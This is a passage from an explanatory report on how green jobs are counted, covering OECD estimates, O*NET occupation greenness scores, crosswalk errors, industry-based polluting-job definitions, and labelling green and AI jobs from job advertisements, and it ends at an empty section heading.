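The cut-off counts a worker with 15% green tasks the same as one whose tasks are all green, and leaves out a worker with 5%. Small changes in the task list can also change the count a lot. If the developers had marked two more tasks as green in the third occupation, the count would have risen from 0 to 1,000, while the intensity measure would have risen from 50 to 150.

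The intensity measure avoids these jumps, but its 150 green jobs, like those from the BLS revenue rule, do not belong to any particular 150 people. The OECD mainly uses the cut-off because it wants to compare workers in green-task jobs with everyone else, for example by pay or education, which requires putting each worker in one group or the other.

The OECD chose the 10% figure to deal with a problem in the data, not to express a view about how much green work makes a job green. The American database distinguishes about 1,000 occupations, but European labour force surveys often report only broad groups, each combining several American occupations. If a single green task were enough, one small specialism could make a whole group count as green, and countries with coarser data would seem to have more green jobs.

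The OECD instead averages the scores of the occupations in a group and applies a 10% cut-off to the average. If one of ten occupations scores 0.5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.05 and the group does not count as green. Tests on detailed American and Canadian data showed that this cut-off kept the share of green jobs fairly stable as the groups became broader. That is a sensible reason to choose 10%, but it means the figure has no special significance as a definition of green work.

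### The OECD's estimate of 18%

In 2021 about 18% of workers across 30 OECD countries had green-task jobs, according to the OECD's *The green transition in local labour markets* (2023). The share ranged from 7% in Western Greece to 35% in the Vilnius region of Lithuania. The green intensity of employment averaged about 4% and ranged from 2% to 7% between the same two regions.

Even if the 18% of workers above the cut-off did all the green tasks, their average score would be only about 4/18, or 0.22, so more than three-quarters of the tasks in these jobs are not green. The measures rank regions in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.93, so the choice between them matters less for comparing regions than for estimating the total.

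The people in green-task jobs differ from the workforce as a whole. Only 28% are women, and most are highly skilled and have a degree or similar qualification. In 19 of the 25 countries with figures for more than one region, the capital region had the highest share of green-task jobs. The American survey of products found a different group of workers, which included many bus drivers.

The share rose only slightly, from 16% in 2011 to almost 18% in 2021, and the OECD concludes that labour markets have not become much greener on average. But because its task lists stay fixed, the share rises when more people work as environmental engineers, and not when builders start doing greener work. The American survey of products did detect that kind of change in construction. The fixed lists also limit comparisons between regions, because an electrician has the same score in Vilnius as in Western Greece.

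Vona argues that intensity measures green employment more accurately. It gives a share of 2% to 3% in the United States, close to the result of the BLS survey of products. Counting everyone in the three groups of green occupations gives about 20%. Leaving out the increased-demand group lowers this to 11%, which Vona still considers clearly too high because it is about four times the survey's figure.

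The agreement with the survey is weaker support than it looks, because the two methods count different workers and their totals have no particular reason to match. A better argument for intensity is that it doesn't count a job with 15% green tasks as a whole green job. But the share of a job's tasks that are green may be a poor guide to the share of time spent on them. The UK's Office for National Statistics accounted for the time spent on each task and estimated that 7% to 8% of British working hours were spent on green tasks in 2019.

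### Green-driven occupations

A year later, another OECD team did not use task scores. In *The jobs that will make the net-zero transition*, a chapter of the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2024*, Bassanini, Garnero and Puymoyen count everyone in all three groups of green occupations, including the increased-demand group. They find that these occupations, which they call "green-driven occupations", employed around 20% of workers across the OECD between 2015 and 2019, from about 15% in Greece to 25% in Estonia. An earlier estimate for the United States, which also included indirectly green jobs, was 19.4%.

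Of the workers in green-driven occupations, 46% were in the enhanced-skills group and only 14% in new and emerging occupations. The other 40% were in the increased-demand group, whose occupations were included because demand for them was likely to grow, not because the work itself had changed.

The chapter includes increased-demand occupations for two reasons. First, it is about whom climate policy will affect, and a policy that creates work for electricians affects them whether or not their tasks are green. Second, the task lists have a gap. O*NET lists no green tasks for forest and conservation technicians because they are in the increased-demand group. They therefore score 0, and a count based on scores misses all of them, even though at least half of their core tasks involve preserving forests.

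The green-driven definition is less suitable for counting people who do green work. It includes customer service representatives, most of whom have nothing to do with the environment, and it counts electricians at oil refineries as well as those at solar farms. Vona also criticises the increased-demand group because the developers' method of choosing its occupations is not transparent. The definition counts workers who support green activities only if their occupation is on the list, so it still leaves out the wind-power firm's accountant.

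### Why 18% and 20% are not as close as they look

The OECD's *The green transition is reshaping regional job markets* presents the 20% of workers in green-driven occupations alongside the 18% estimate, which it describes as more conservative because it leaves out workers not directly involved in green tasks. This suggests that such workers make up only about 2% of employment. But the increased-demand group alone makes up 40% of workers in green-driven occupations, or 8% of all employment. Without that group, green-driven occupations employ only about 12% of workers.

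That 12% should be an upper limit for the OECD's earlier estimate. Only new and enhanced occupations have listed green tasks, so every occupation that passes the 10% cut-off must belong to one of those two groups. Yet the earlier estimate is 18%. The two studies cover somewhat different countries and years, but the difference in years can explain little of the gap, because the share of workers in green-driven occupations grew by only 2% between 2011 and 2022, which is less than half a percentage point.

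The most likely explanation is how each study translates American occupations into the broader groups used elsewhere. Suppose a group contains a specialized occupation with 100 workers and a score of 0.5, and an ordinary one with 900 workers and a score of 0. The 2023 study takes the simple average of the scores, 0.25, which is above the cut-off, and counts all 1,000 workers. The 2024 study weights each occupation by its number of workers and counts 10%, or 100 people.

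The OECD says its 2023 figures are probably upper-bound estimates for this reason. Bassanini and colleagues also cite Causa, Nguyen and Soldani, who used a similar cut-off with the newer translation method and found that 8% of jobs in European countries were green. The 18% figure may therefore be about twice as high as it should be for Europe, even if one accepts the 10% cut-off.

### Polluting jobs, defined partly by industry

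The OECD also counts polluting jobs, which it identifies partly by industry. No database lists polluting tasks the way O*NET lists green ones, so the 2023 study follows a method by Vona and co-authors that starts with American data on eight pollutants, including carbon dioxide, lead and fine particles. An industry is highly polluting if it is in the top 5% of emitters for at least three of the eight, and 62 industries meet this test. An occupation is polluting if it has no green tasks and is at least seven times more likely to be found in those industries than in others.

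Suppose furnace operators make up 14 in every 1,000 workers in the polluting industries and 1 in every 1,000 elsewhere. The occupation counts as polluting because it is 14 times as common in the polluting industries. Accounting does not count, because accountants are about as common in the polluting industries as elsewhere. The label applies to everyone in the occupation, whatever the employer, so a steelworks' accountant does not have a polluting job by this definition, although the job may disappear if the steelworks closes.

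The method labels an occupation as polluting based on the industries where its workers tend to work, and ignores which industry each worker is actually in. It also doesn't check whether the furnace operator's own tasks cause pollution. In manufacturing, 30% of jobs are green-task jobs and 50% are polluting. The green share is based on what people in an occupation do and the polluting share on where they tend to work, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale.

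The 2024 study uses a similar rule for greenhouse-gas-intensive occupations. It identifies industries with high emissions relative to the value they produce, then selects occupations whose share of workers in those industries is at least seven times the share for all employees. For example, if those industries employed 5% of all employees, an occupation would need at least 35% of its workers in them to qualify. About 6% of OECD workers are in such occupations.

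In this study, unlike the 2023 one, an occupation can be both green-driven and greenhouse gas-intensive, and 2.3% of workers are in such occupations. Most of the overlap is in the enhanced-skills group, where the work is changing but many of the jobs are still in high-emission industries. Bassanini and colleagues note that someone in such an industry may still be doing the old, non-green version of the job.

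The industry-based and task-based methods can give the same worker opposite labels. A furnace operator at a mill that makes all its steel from scrap had a green job in the American survey of products. The OECD's 2023 method counts the same job as polluting if furnace operators pass the seven-times test, which seems likely, and have no listed green tasks.

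## Where occupation scores mislabel workers

Suppose a solar panel installer, a roofer replacing the old covering, and an electrician connecting the panels are working on the same roof. The O*NET lists give the installer a greenness score of 1, the roofer between 0.3 and 0.5, and the electrician 0. A roofer laying ordinary shingles on a house without panels gets the same score as the first roofer, and an electrician at an oil refinery gets the same score as the one connecting the panels.

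A greenness score describes an occupation, so everyone with the same job title gets the same score, whatever tasks they do. Villani, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2025) argue in *Green Jobs. A critique of the occupational approach* that relying on titles labels some ordinary jobs as green and leaves out people who are essential to the green transition. Their paper comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, which published Vona's guide to the method four years earlier.

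### Different work under the same title

Vona's two readings of a score lead to very different errors under a cut-off. Specialist car technicians score between 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose the score is 0.4 and a region has 1,000 of them. The OECD's 10% cut-off counts all 1,000 jobs as green. If 400 technicians repair only hybrids and 600 repair only diesel cars, 600 of those jobs are false positives. If all 1,000 spend two days a week on hybrids, nobody is entirely mislabelled. The score is the same in both cases, so a college that relies on it can't tell whether 600 technicians need retraining or none.

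A stricter cut-off replaces these errors with others. Vona describes a study of the Obama stimulus in which Popp and co-authors counted only occupations with a score of 1 when they looked for green energy jobs. That cut-off would exclude all 1,000 technicians, and any who repair only hybrids would become false negatives.

The errors are largest for broad titles. O*NET's enhanced-skills group includes general and operations managers, who held 1.5% of American jobs in 2011–12, and heavy truck drivers, who held 1.2%. A count of everyone in green occupations includes all of them, and together they number about as many workers as the American survey of green products counted in total in 2011. Even the new and emerging group includes robotics technicians, some of whom presumably maintain robots that weld petrol cars.

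Work under the same job title also differs between places. Vona points out that construction workers may do greener work in regions that are insulating homes and building renewable power plants than in regions that allow fracking. He therefore recommends reading regional figures as measures of exposure to the green transition. He concedes a lot here, because a region can be highly exposed to the transition and still do little green work.

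The same problem affects research on pay. Cass et al. (2026) report that estimates of how much more green jobs pay typically range from 4% to 10%, but that none cleanly separates the effect of green tasks from that of other features of green work. Occupation scores make this especially hard. If most roofers in the data never work on solar panels, comparing their pay with bricklayers' mostly measures the difference between the two trades rather than the effect of green tasks.

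### Essential workers whose titles carry no green tasks

Electricians score 0 only because they are in the increased-demand group, which has no listed green tasks. A count based on these scores therefore misses every electrician who wires a solar farm.

These gaps may be common. In *How green are jobs for the energy transition?*, Gasparini, Bakens and colleagues used an input-output model, which traces spending through suppliers, to estimate the labour that Dutch investment in energy technologies would require. They compared the results with O*NET and with ESCO, the EU's classification of skills and occupations, and found that only a minority of the occupations associated with the energy transition were green. Some of the others may be correctly labelled as not green if the aim is to find work with green content, since a clerk who orders cable for a wind farm does ordinary clerical work.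 That label is harder to defend for the electrician, whose work on the roof is part of the same installation as the solar installer's.

One remedy is to count the whole increased-demand group, as Bassanini and colleagues did for the OECD. Skills Development Scotland's *Green Jobs in Scotland* does the same, on the grounds that the move to net zero will affect a much broader range of jobs than the obviously green ones. But a researcher who has only job titles must count all electricians, none of them, or the same fraction of each.

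Occupation scores leave out most ancillary workers by design, but they don't consistently separate a worker's tasks from the employer's business. O*NET marks all 13 tasks of solar sales representatives as green, but only 4 of the 38 tasks of sales representatives for other technical products. Both groups find out what customers need, suggest products and estimate costs. The solar representative scores 1 because of what the employer sells, which is also how the industry-based method classifies workers.

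Villani and colleagues call the task definitions arbitrary, and the distribution of scores partly supports this. According to Vona, occupations score either between 0 and 0.5 or exactly 1, with nothing in between. If the developers had judged every task separately, at least a few occupations would probably have 70% or 80% green tasks. The developers seem to have treated some titles as green from the start and marked every task under them as green.

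### How a crosswalk makes accountants slightly green

Researchers introduce more errors when they apply the scores outside the United States. They need a crosswalk, a table that translates the codes of one classification into those of another, and they usually have to average the scores too.

The averaging starts in the United States, because O*NET divides occupations more finely than American employment statistics do. The statistics have one code for industrial managers, which O*NET splits into seven specialisms. Five of them, including managers of hydroelectric and biomass plants, score 1, while ordinary industrial managers and quality control managers score 0. The simple average is 5/7, so roughly 70% of the country's industrial managers would count as green. Chief executives get 0.5 because the only other specialism under their code is chief sustainability officer.

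The correct average would weight each specialism by its number of workers, but nobody publishes those numbers. Vona and his co-authors instead set the scores of both groups to 0 by hand. This leaves out the managers of hydroelectric plants, a much smaller error than counting 70% of all industrial managers as green.

The researcher next translates the American codes into ISCO. One American code can match several ISCO codes and vice versa, so the researcher has to decide how to divide or combine the scores. The researcher then has to average the scores again, because the European labour force survey reports only broad ISCO groups. Figures by Gilli and co-authors, which Vona reproduces, show that some of these groups include people with very different scores.

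| ISCO group | Average score | Effect on people in the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electrotechnology engineers | 0.136 | Telecommunications engineers rise from 0; electrical engineers fall from 0.25 |
| Machinery mechanics and repairers | 0.077 | Specialist car technicians fall from between 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Finance professionals | 0.068 | Accountants rise from 0 |

A 10% cut-off applied to these averages would count telecommunications engineers as green and leave out the technicians who repair hybrids. Counting fractions of jobs removes the need for a cut-off, but the fractions are still averages. At 0.068 each, 100,000 accountants would add 6,800 green jobs to a country's total, although the original scores give accountants none. The task-based count would then include the accountant at the wind-power firm, but with the same score as the accountant at the steelworks.

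These errors tend to inflate the total, as they probably did in the OECD's 18% estimate. Vona concludes that using O*NET scores with such coarse data to estimate green employment in Europe is "useless or misleading". He also considers it a warning sign that a study with more detailed Dutch codes found a much larger green share than in the United States. That is weaker evidence, because the Netherlands may actually have more green jobs.

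France offers a better check because Onemev, an official body that monitors green jobs, has drawn up a list of core green occupations, which the main national surveys have included since 2021. In *Using O\*NET green jobs and tasks in Europe?*, Bachelot (2024) carefully translated the O*NET categories through ISCO and compared them with this list in French labour force data. Bachelot found significant mismatches, even for the O*NET categories closest to the French list, and traced them to both the concepts and the method.

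The comparison does not show which list is right, because both label whole occupations and neither records what a particular French roofer does. But Bachelot's data were unusually detailed, and his translation was more careful than those in earlier studies. If his version still fits poorly, there is little reason to trust studies that used coarser codes, and he doubts some of those studies himself.

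*The green side of productivity*, an OECD working paper, translates the scores into the most detailed level of ISCO, tries several ways of weighting them, and tests the results on Portuguese data that link workers to their employers. The relationship between a firm's greenness and its productivity is robust to the choice of weights. This is reassuring for comparing firms but less helpful for counting green jobs, because every version of the scores starts from the same American tasks and could share the same errors.

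### An old American task list

Even a perfect crosswalk would work only if people with the same job title did the same work in every country. Vona says this is true only if the tasks in an occupation mainly reflect the technology in use and countries adopt the same technology at roughly the same time. He doubts the second condition, especially for green technology. Countries generate electricity in very different ways, for example, and the differences persist because they depend on long-term energy strategy. An American list of what power plant operators do may therefore fit one European country reasonably well and another badly.

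The list is also old. O*NET first published it in June 2011 with 1,369 green tasks, and the final version has only 17 more. O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records a single update to the green tasks, for six occupations, in release 17.0.

O*NET removed the lists of green occupations and green tasks from its database in release 24.2, in early 2020. The release notes give no reason and refer anyone who wants the files to the archived 24.1 edition. Vona's guide, published the following year, cites O*NET's updates to tasks every three to five years as an advantage of the task-based method. Ordinary tasks do get those updates, but the green ones were no longer in the database by then.

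O*NET tried a replacement in *Green Topics* (Lewis, Morris and Gregory, 2022), which linked occupations and courses to topics such as conservation and energy efficiency, mainly by analysing language. This approach moved away from treating green jobs as a separate set. On its *Additional Initiatives* page, as revised in 2024, O*NET still described such concepts as affecting a broad range of occupations and promised further research. After the 2025 revision, the page no longer mentioned the green work, and O*NET now files the 2022 report under "Retired Initiatives".

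Researchers can still download the archived lists, but they have to be careful when combining them with newer data. Suppose an occupation had 5 green tasks out of 20, for a score of 0.25. If O*NET has since added five tasks, all about heat pumps, a researcher who matches the old green list to the new task list will find 5 green tasks out of 25. The score falls to 0.20 even though the work has become greener. Using the archived edition for everything avoids this drop, but it leaves out the heat pump tasks.

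### The test on 24 European countries

Villani and colleagues also applied the O*NET method to 24 European countries and found virtually no net creation of green jobs between 2011 and 2022. They found no meaningful correlation between the presence of green jobs and various environmental indicators, either for whole economies or for sectors. They conclude that the method is inadequate for assessing how the green transition affects the labour market.

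The first result depends heavily on the fixed scores. The true change in the green intensity of employment has two parts:

change in intensity = sum of (old score × change in the occupation's share of employment) + sum of (new share of employment × change in the occupation's score)

Fixed occupation scores miss changes in the work done within an occupation. Suppose car technicians make up 1% of employment throughout, while the proportion who work on hybrid and electric cars doubles from 30% to 60%. Green intensity rises by 0.3 percentage points, which is a lot when the OECD average is about 4%, but a fixed score of 0.3 for car technicians would show no change.

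Coarse codes also hide some movement between occupations. A telecommunications engineer who becomes an electrical engineer moves from a score of 0 to 0.25, but both jobs fall in the same ISCO group, so the European figures stay the same.

The test therefore shows that, on balance, few people moved into the groups of occupations that score higher on the American list. This matters because some forecasts of the green transition involve large numbers of people changing occupation. But the test doesn't show that the amount of green work stayed the same.

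The missing part is probably large. In the American survey of green products, green jobs in construction grew even as construction employment fell, and Eurostat's count of jobs in environmental goods and services rose by about 60% between 2014 and 2023. Some of those may be existing jobs whose products came to count as green, but fixed scores miss that kind of change. So the finding of no net job creation is better evidence against the method than evidence that the transition created no green jobs, and Villani and colleagues use it to criticize the method.

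The lack of correlation is harder to interpret, because even a perfect count of green jobs might not track environmental indicators. A country with badly polluted land may employ many people to clean it up. A country may also make equipment that cuts emissions elsewhere. Vona cites an estimate that green production accounts for 2% to 2.5% of European manufacturing on average but up to 10% in Denmark. A Danish turbine installed in Poland replaces Polish coal. The missing correlation is a reason not to use the share of green jobs to measure environmental progress, but it does little to identify which workers are mislabeled.

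### The defence of occupation scores

In his guide, Vona accepts many of these criticisms and treats them as reasons to use the scores properly. He mainly advises keeping the score continuous, because he says dividing occupations into green and non-green overstates green employment about fivefold. If the score is right on average, the errors for individual roofers cancel out and the national total is correct. This is a good defence of the total, but it doesn't justify labelling individual workers, because nobody knows which roofers do the green work.

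He also insists on detailed occupation codes. Employer and employee records in the Netherlands, France and Germany have finer codes than the European labour force survey, although he expects even these to need correction by hand. Where only broad groups are available, he suggests measuring skills instead of greenness, because similar occupations tend to share skills. Electrical and telecommunications engineers need much the same knowledge, so averaging their skill scores causes much less distortion than averaging their greenness scores, which are 0.25 and 0.

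This weakens the European test as an argument against Vona, since Villani and colleagues tested a version of the method that he had already warned against. He says that data for all EU countries come only in broad groups, so a study of 24 countries could hardly have followed his advice. Most people comparing European countries are likely to use the same version, however.

Detailed codes correct the averages for chief executives and accountants, but they don't update the task list, give electricians any green tasks, or separate technicians who repair hybrids from those who repair diesel cars. Vona replies that labour economists accept the same kind of uncertainty when they use occupations to measure which regions are exposed to automation, but that acceptance doesn't make the practice accurate.

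Apostel and Barslund cite Dierdorff and colleagues, who helped develop the O*NET lists, for the argument that counting by employer may be more reliable than counting by occupation for the total number of green jobs. An employer's workforce can be scaled by the share of its output that is green, which is hard to do for an occupation. Vona and his co-authors object that green output may need more or less labour than other output. Both arguments have merit, so a researcher who needs only a total could reasonably use either method.

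To find out which workers do green tasks, researchers need data on individual jobs. Germany has surveyed workers about their tasks since 1979, so its data can show different tasks for two electrical engineers at different companies. But the survey covers only 19 tasks and does not define any as green. Two of the researchers who wrote the European critique later co-wrote a 2025 Joint Research Centre paper on surveying the green and digital transitions in workplaces. Other researchers use job advertisements. With these, *Emerging skills and wage gaps in the low carbon transition* (Saussay et al., 2025) can distinguish engineers who connect renewable power to the grid from other electrical engineers.

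## Classifying individual jobs from the text of advertisements

An occupation score is the same for every electrician, but a job advertisement describes one job, so a researcher can label some electricians' jobs green but not others. Because there are millions of advertisements, researchers use software to search each one for particular skills. The method is task-based, so the employer's industry should not affect the label.

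### From the text to a label

Most large studies start with data from Lightcast, a company that collects advertisements from job boards and employers' websites. Its software records each advertisement's job title, occupation, location and, if stated, salary. It also matches the wording to entries in a standard list that now has more than 30,000 skills. An advertisement for someone to "fit PV panels on domestic roofs" might produce the entries "Photovoltaics" and "Roofing".

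The researcher then decides which entries count as green or AI-related. Some researchers adopt an existing list, some derive one from documents such as patents, and some ask language models to judge each entry. Finally, the researcher applies a rule that turns matches into a label. The simplest and most common rule labels a job green if its advertisement contains at least one skill from the green list.

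The software can misread a sentence, and the list can contain the wrong skills. Even without these errors, a single match may reveal little about the job.

### Eleven million British advertisements

Bone and colleagues applied the one-match rule to about eleven million UK advertisements from 2018 to mid-2024. Their lists contain 157 AI skills and 259 green skills. Their figures for broad occupations imply that about 0.8% of the advertisements were for AI jobs and 1.2% for green jobs.

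An industry-based count would miss many of these. In finance and insurance, 2.2% of advertisements listed AI skills, not far below the 2.8% in information and communication, so a machine-learning engineer at a bank is not a rare exception. Green skills were more concentrated, appearing in 10.7% of advertisements in mining, quarrying and utilities and 2.6% in construction, the next highest industry. But even in mining, quarrying and utilities, almost nine in ten advertisements listed no green skill.

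The industry figures have a serious weakness because recruitment agencies post many of the advertisements. Agencies belong to administration and support services, an industry with 52% of the advertisements but only 9% of UK jobs. If a bank hires an engineer through an agency, the job may not appear under finance. The AI label is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the industry code.

Between 2018 and 2023, the share of advertisements with green skills grew by 67% and the share with AI skills by 21%. The AI share fell in 2022, when technology companies were laying people off, and rose quickly after 2023. Bone and colleagues' 2025 article gives the same growth figure for AI.

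A version from November 2023 reported nearly the opposite. It covered about a million advertisements from 2019 to 2022 and used an older classification of skills. AI advertisements rose by 155%, green ones by 88% and others by 71%. Relative to the others, AI advertisements grew by about 49% and green ones by about 10%. The dates are unlikely to explain the reversal, since the earlier data ended in 2022, a bad year for AI hiring. The new sample and the new skill lists are more likely causes, which is a good reason to be wary of growth rates produced this way.

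The wage results also changed, but by less. Bone and colleagues estimate that an AI skill raises the advertised salary by 23%, up from 16% in the first version, comparing jobs with the same required education and experience in the same region, year, industry and broad occupation. By the same method, a master's degree adds 13% and a doctorate 33%. Green jobs pay only 3% to 4% more than similar jobs that are not green. Bone and colleagues call this green premium insignificant in a caption, but mark it as statistically significant in the table beneath.

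The 23% premium probably overstates what AI skills themselves are worth. The study sorts occupations into only nine groups, so it compares a machine-learning engineer with all professionals, including nurses and teachers, rather than with other software engineers. The premium also changes from year to year. In 2023 it was 18% for AI skills and 8% for green ones, a much smaller gap than the year before.

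### Low-carbon jobs within an occupation

Vona, who helped devise the greenness score, also co-wrote two studies that use advertisements to compare jobs within the same occupation. In the first, Saussay et al. analysed 200 million American advertisements from 2010 to 2019. They looked only for low-carbon jobs, which contribute directly to cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

People disagree about what counts as low-carbon, so Saussay et al. tried to avoid writing the list of skills themselves. They started from three existing sources: O\*NET's green tasks, patents for climate technologies, and a list of products for low-carbon transport. An algorithm extracted 35 keywords typical of the green material, such as "solar" and "wind turbine". It then searched Lightcast's list, which had about 16,000 skills at the time, for entries that matched a keyword, had a similar meaning or appeared mainly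 in the green material. Finally, it added closely related skills, so "Solar Panels" led to "Solar Photovoltaic Panels".

The method still needed human judgement. Saussay et al. had to remove product names such as Solaris, an operating system, and Greenplum, a database. They also removed nuclear power and water treatment, which fell outside their target. About 1.8 million advertisements contained at least one of the remaining 389 skills.

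After adjusting for the size of each occupation, Saussay et al. estimate that 0.9% of American jobs were low-carbon, compared with 3.2% using O\*NET scores. They conclude that earlier studies exaggerated how many jobs the green transition had created. But when they kept only the low-carbon tasks in O\*NET, the scores gave 1.5%. So about three-quarters of the gap comes from the narrower definition, and only the remaining 0.6 percentage points come from the change of method.

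The study is more useful for showing changes within occupations, which a fixed occupation score would not show. The low-carbon share of engineering advertisements fell from 5.5% to 3.9% over the decade, while the share rose in construction and in installation and maintenance.

Low-carbon jobs also call for more skills than other jobs in the same occupation. Advertisements for low-carbon engineers list 16.2 skills on average, against 11.9 for other engineers. In construction and extraction, the figures are 10.0 and 6.3. These averages exclude the skills used to classify a job as low-carbon. The gap shrinks to between 1.6 and 3 skills among advertisements from the same firm.

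Part of the gap may come from the one-match rule. An advertisement with 15 skills has more chances to match the list than one with 5, so the rule tends to select long advertisements. Leaving out the matching skills reduces this bias but may not remove it.

In six groups of occupations with many low-carbon jobs, advertised wages were 6.5% higher for low-carbon jobs than for other jobs, or 3.7% higher when comparing jobs at the same firm. This premium fell over the decade, and for engineers and scientists it was negative by 2017–2019. Only about a fifth of the advertisements gave a wage, so all these figures come from employers who chose to publish one.

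### Seven language models choose the green skills

The second study, *Returns to green tasks in Europe* by Cass, Frattini and colleagues (2026), covers 29 European countries from 2018 to 2023. It used seven large language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to identify green skills from their names, without the text of the advertisements.

Each model classified a skill using up to three questions. The first was whether the skill was specific to an environmental activity, based on an EU regulation. The second was which of nine activities it belonged to, such as cutting emissions from buildings or managing waste. The third was whether the skill was too vague to identify green work. For example, "Water Treatment" can be part of waste management, but many jobs that involve it have no specifically environmental purpose.

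After the first question, the seven models' lists of candidate skills ranged from 367 to 2,364 entries. In the end, only 207 skills were on all seven lists. Cass and colleagues accepted most skills that a majority of the models had selected and reviewed the borderline ones by hand, removing 26 false positives and restoring 29 false negatives. The final list has 591 skills. They also count every advertisement for 17 specialised job titles as green, whatever skills it lists.

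They then applied other lists to the same advertisements, with very different results.

| List of green skills | Green share of jobs, 29 countries |
| --- | --- |
| ESCO, the EU's classification | 13.2% |
| Cass and colleagues, broad version | 3.7% |
| Cass and colleagues, main version | 3.3% |
| Lightcast | 2.3% |
| Cass and colleagues, narrow version | 1.6% |

Cass and colleagues validate their list mainly by showing that all these lists rank countries and occupations similarly. That supports comparisons between countries, but it doesn't show how many green jobs there are, and one list gives almost six times as many as another. ESCO's own report notes a problem with false positives, so 13.2% is probably far too high.

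Studies that start from the same list can still disagree. In *Let's get green*, Colombo, De Santo and Trentini (2025) also began with ESCO's green skills, added terms from an EU training agency, and labelled only 5% of 29 million European advertisements green. They left out ESCO's entries for knowledge of a subject and used only advertisements with wage information. Cass and colleagues also weighted their shares by employment, while the 5% is not weighted this way.

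Both studies find green jobs that occupation scores miss. Cass and colleagues label 13.1% of jobs in electrical and electronic trades green, whereas O\*NET gives electricians a score of 0. The group includes solar installers, so the share for ordinary electricians is probably lower, but labelling either all or none of these jobs green is clearly wrong. Colombo and colleagues find green advertisements in occupations with an OECD greenness score of 0, and these offer higher wages than other advertisements for the same occupations.

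Cass and colleagues estimate a green wage premium of 5.5% within fairly detailed occupations, using 20.8 million advertisements from 12 countries. Where they know the employer, the premium is 5.9%, but it falls to 3.0% when they compare green and other jobs at the same firm. About half of the premium therefore arises because firms that advertise green jobs tend to pay more for other jobs too. After they also account for general skills, such as management, the premium for the green tasks themselves is about 2%. If some labels are wrong at random, the true figure is a little higher, because mislabelled jobs make the two groups look more alike.

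They describe this 2% as an order of magnitude smaller than the British premium for AI skills. That comparison is loose, because the British estimate uses much broader occupations and does not compare jobs at the same firm. The British study's own figures, 23% for AI skills and 3% to 4% for green skills, are a fairer comparison and still show a large gap.

### A receptionist at an AI company

Suppose an advertisement begins, "We build machine learning tools for hospitals," then asks for a friendly receptionist who can manage a diary. The job involves no AI, but "Machine Learning" is on the British list. Bone and colleagues illustrate their method with an advertisement in which the software took skills from all parts of the text, including headlines. If it also takes skills from the description of the company, the method will count the receptionist's job as an AI job.

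A company may put the same opening paragraph on every advertisement. If an AI company has 20 vacancies, 5 of them for engineers, a single phrase in that paragraph can cause all 20 to be labelled as AI jobs. The method then classifies by industry in practice, even without industry codes. The same could happen at a solar company. Saussay et al. say that their approach leaves out office staff at low-carbon firms, but this works only if the skills data exclude the firm's description of itself.

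The British figures allow a rough check for mislabelled jobs. An AI skill appeared in 0.2% of advertisements for administrative and secretarial jobs and 1.3% of those for professional jobs, which suggests that few receptionists get the AI label by mistake. Mislabelling seems more likely with green skills, which appeared in 0.9% of administrative and secretarial advertisements and 1.3% of professional ones. Some clerks do handle environmental permits, but it would be surprising if green work were nearly as common in clerical jobs as in professional ones. Some of these matches may come from company descriptions.

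Still, administrative and secretarial jobs make up only about 6% of green advertisements and 2% of AI ones, so mislabelling them can't change the totals much. The same company descriptions would also affect how advertisements for accountants, personnel managers and sales staff are labelled. Those errors are harder to spot because these workers share occupational groups with people who do green or AI work.

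### Incidental skills

An incidental skill can cause the same error even when the software reads the advertisement correctly. A café that asks its staff to help with recycling may be advertising a green job under the British rule, because "Recycling" is on the list, along with "Meter Reading" and "Gas Meter Systems". The AI list includes "Interactive Kiosk" and "Programmatic Media Buying" (using software to buy advertising space). It also includes "ChatGPT" and "AI Copywriting", so it counts copywriters who use chatbots along with the engineers who build them.

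Requiring two matches would remove the café worker, but it would also remove a refuse collector whose advertisement lists only "Waste Collection", and it would keep the receptionist if the company's description mentioned both machine learning and chatbots. Bone and colleagues require only one match because a higher threshold would quickly reduce the number of labelled advertisements. This practical reason doesn't show that one match is enough. They find that the wage premium for AI jobs rises as they require more AI skills, as one would expect if the one-match rule includes many jobs where AI is marginal.

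Another option is to measure how much of an advertisement is green. Delaporte, Escudero and Adamczyk (2025) describe the ILO's method, which uses a dictionary of 472 green terms, in *Measuring the Greenness of Jobs in Emerging Economies*. They searched advertisements from Brazil, Russia, South Africa and Uruguay and divided the number of green tasks in each one by the total number of tasks and skills it mentioned. A job is "darker green" if its share is at or above the average for green advertisements, and "lighter green" if it is below. The café job, with one green task among perhaps ten requirements, would probably be lighter green. Users who want a stricter count can leave out the lighter green jobs.

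### Essential tasks that the employer leaves out

Researchers can't identify a task from an advertisement that doesn't mention it. A solar farm may advertise for "a qualified electrician with a driving licence" because applicants will know what the company does. Delaporte and colleagues warn that employers take some tasks for granted, so advertisements can understate green work.

Refuse collection may be an example. Waste management is one of the nine green activities in the European study, so most jobs for refuse collectors should count as green. However, only 35% of jobs in the group that includes them are classified that way. The group includes other manual workers, but the share may also be low because some advertisements for refuse collectors ask only for people who can lift heavy bins and start at five in the morning.

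Cass and colleagues' 17 green job titles help when a job's title shows that it is green, but they don't help identify an electrician at a solar farm. Combining the advertisement's text with the employer's industry would find that electrician, but it would also pick up an electrician who maintains the lights in a solar company's head office.

This kind of error can also grow over time. If every new building has to meet strict energy standards, builders may stop mentioning them in advertisements, and the count of green jobs will fall even though the work is getting greener. Skill lists also go out of date. The British AI list includes Google Bard but not Gemini, Google's name for the same chatbot since February 2024.

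### How often the labels are wrong

Researchers would need to check a sample of advertisements by hand to measure the error rate, including some without the label. They would need to find what share of the labelled jobs involve green or AI tasks, and what share of the jobs with such tasks got the label. They would also have to ask the employer or the worker about tasks the advertisement left out.

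The validation figures above measure different things. Cass and colleagues' 26 false positives and 29 false negatives are skills rather than jobs, and misclassifying one common skill can mislabel thousands of jobs. Saussay et al. find a strong correlation between their low-carbon shares and O\*NET scores across broad occupations, but this correlation doesn't show whether they picked the right jobs within each occupation.

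Delaporte and colleagues checked how advertisements used 20 potentially ambiguous words and kept in their dictionary only those that had the intended meaning at least 75% of the time. Up to a quarter of the matches for a word they kept could therefore be wrong. That limit applies only to the 20 words they checked, so it is not an error rate for the whole dictionary.

Green and AI jobs are rare, so many of the jobs a method labels green or AI can be false positives even if its error rate is low. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 advertisements are for AI jobs. A method finds 900 of them but also mislabels 0.5% of the other 99,000, or 495. It reports 1,395 AI jobs, of which 35% are false positives, although it classified more than 99% of the advertisements correctly.

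### Why advertisements are a poor measure of employment

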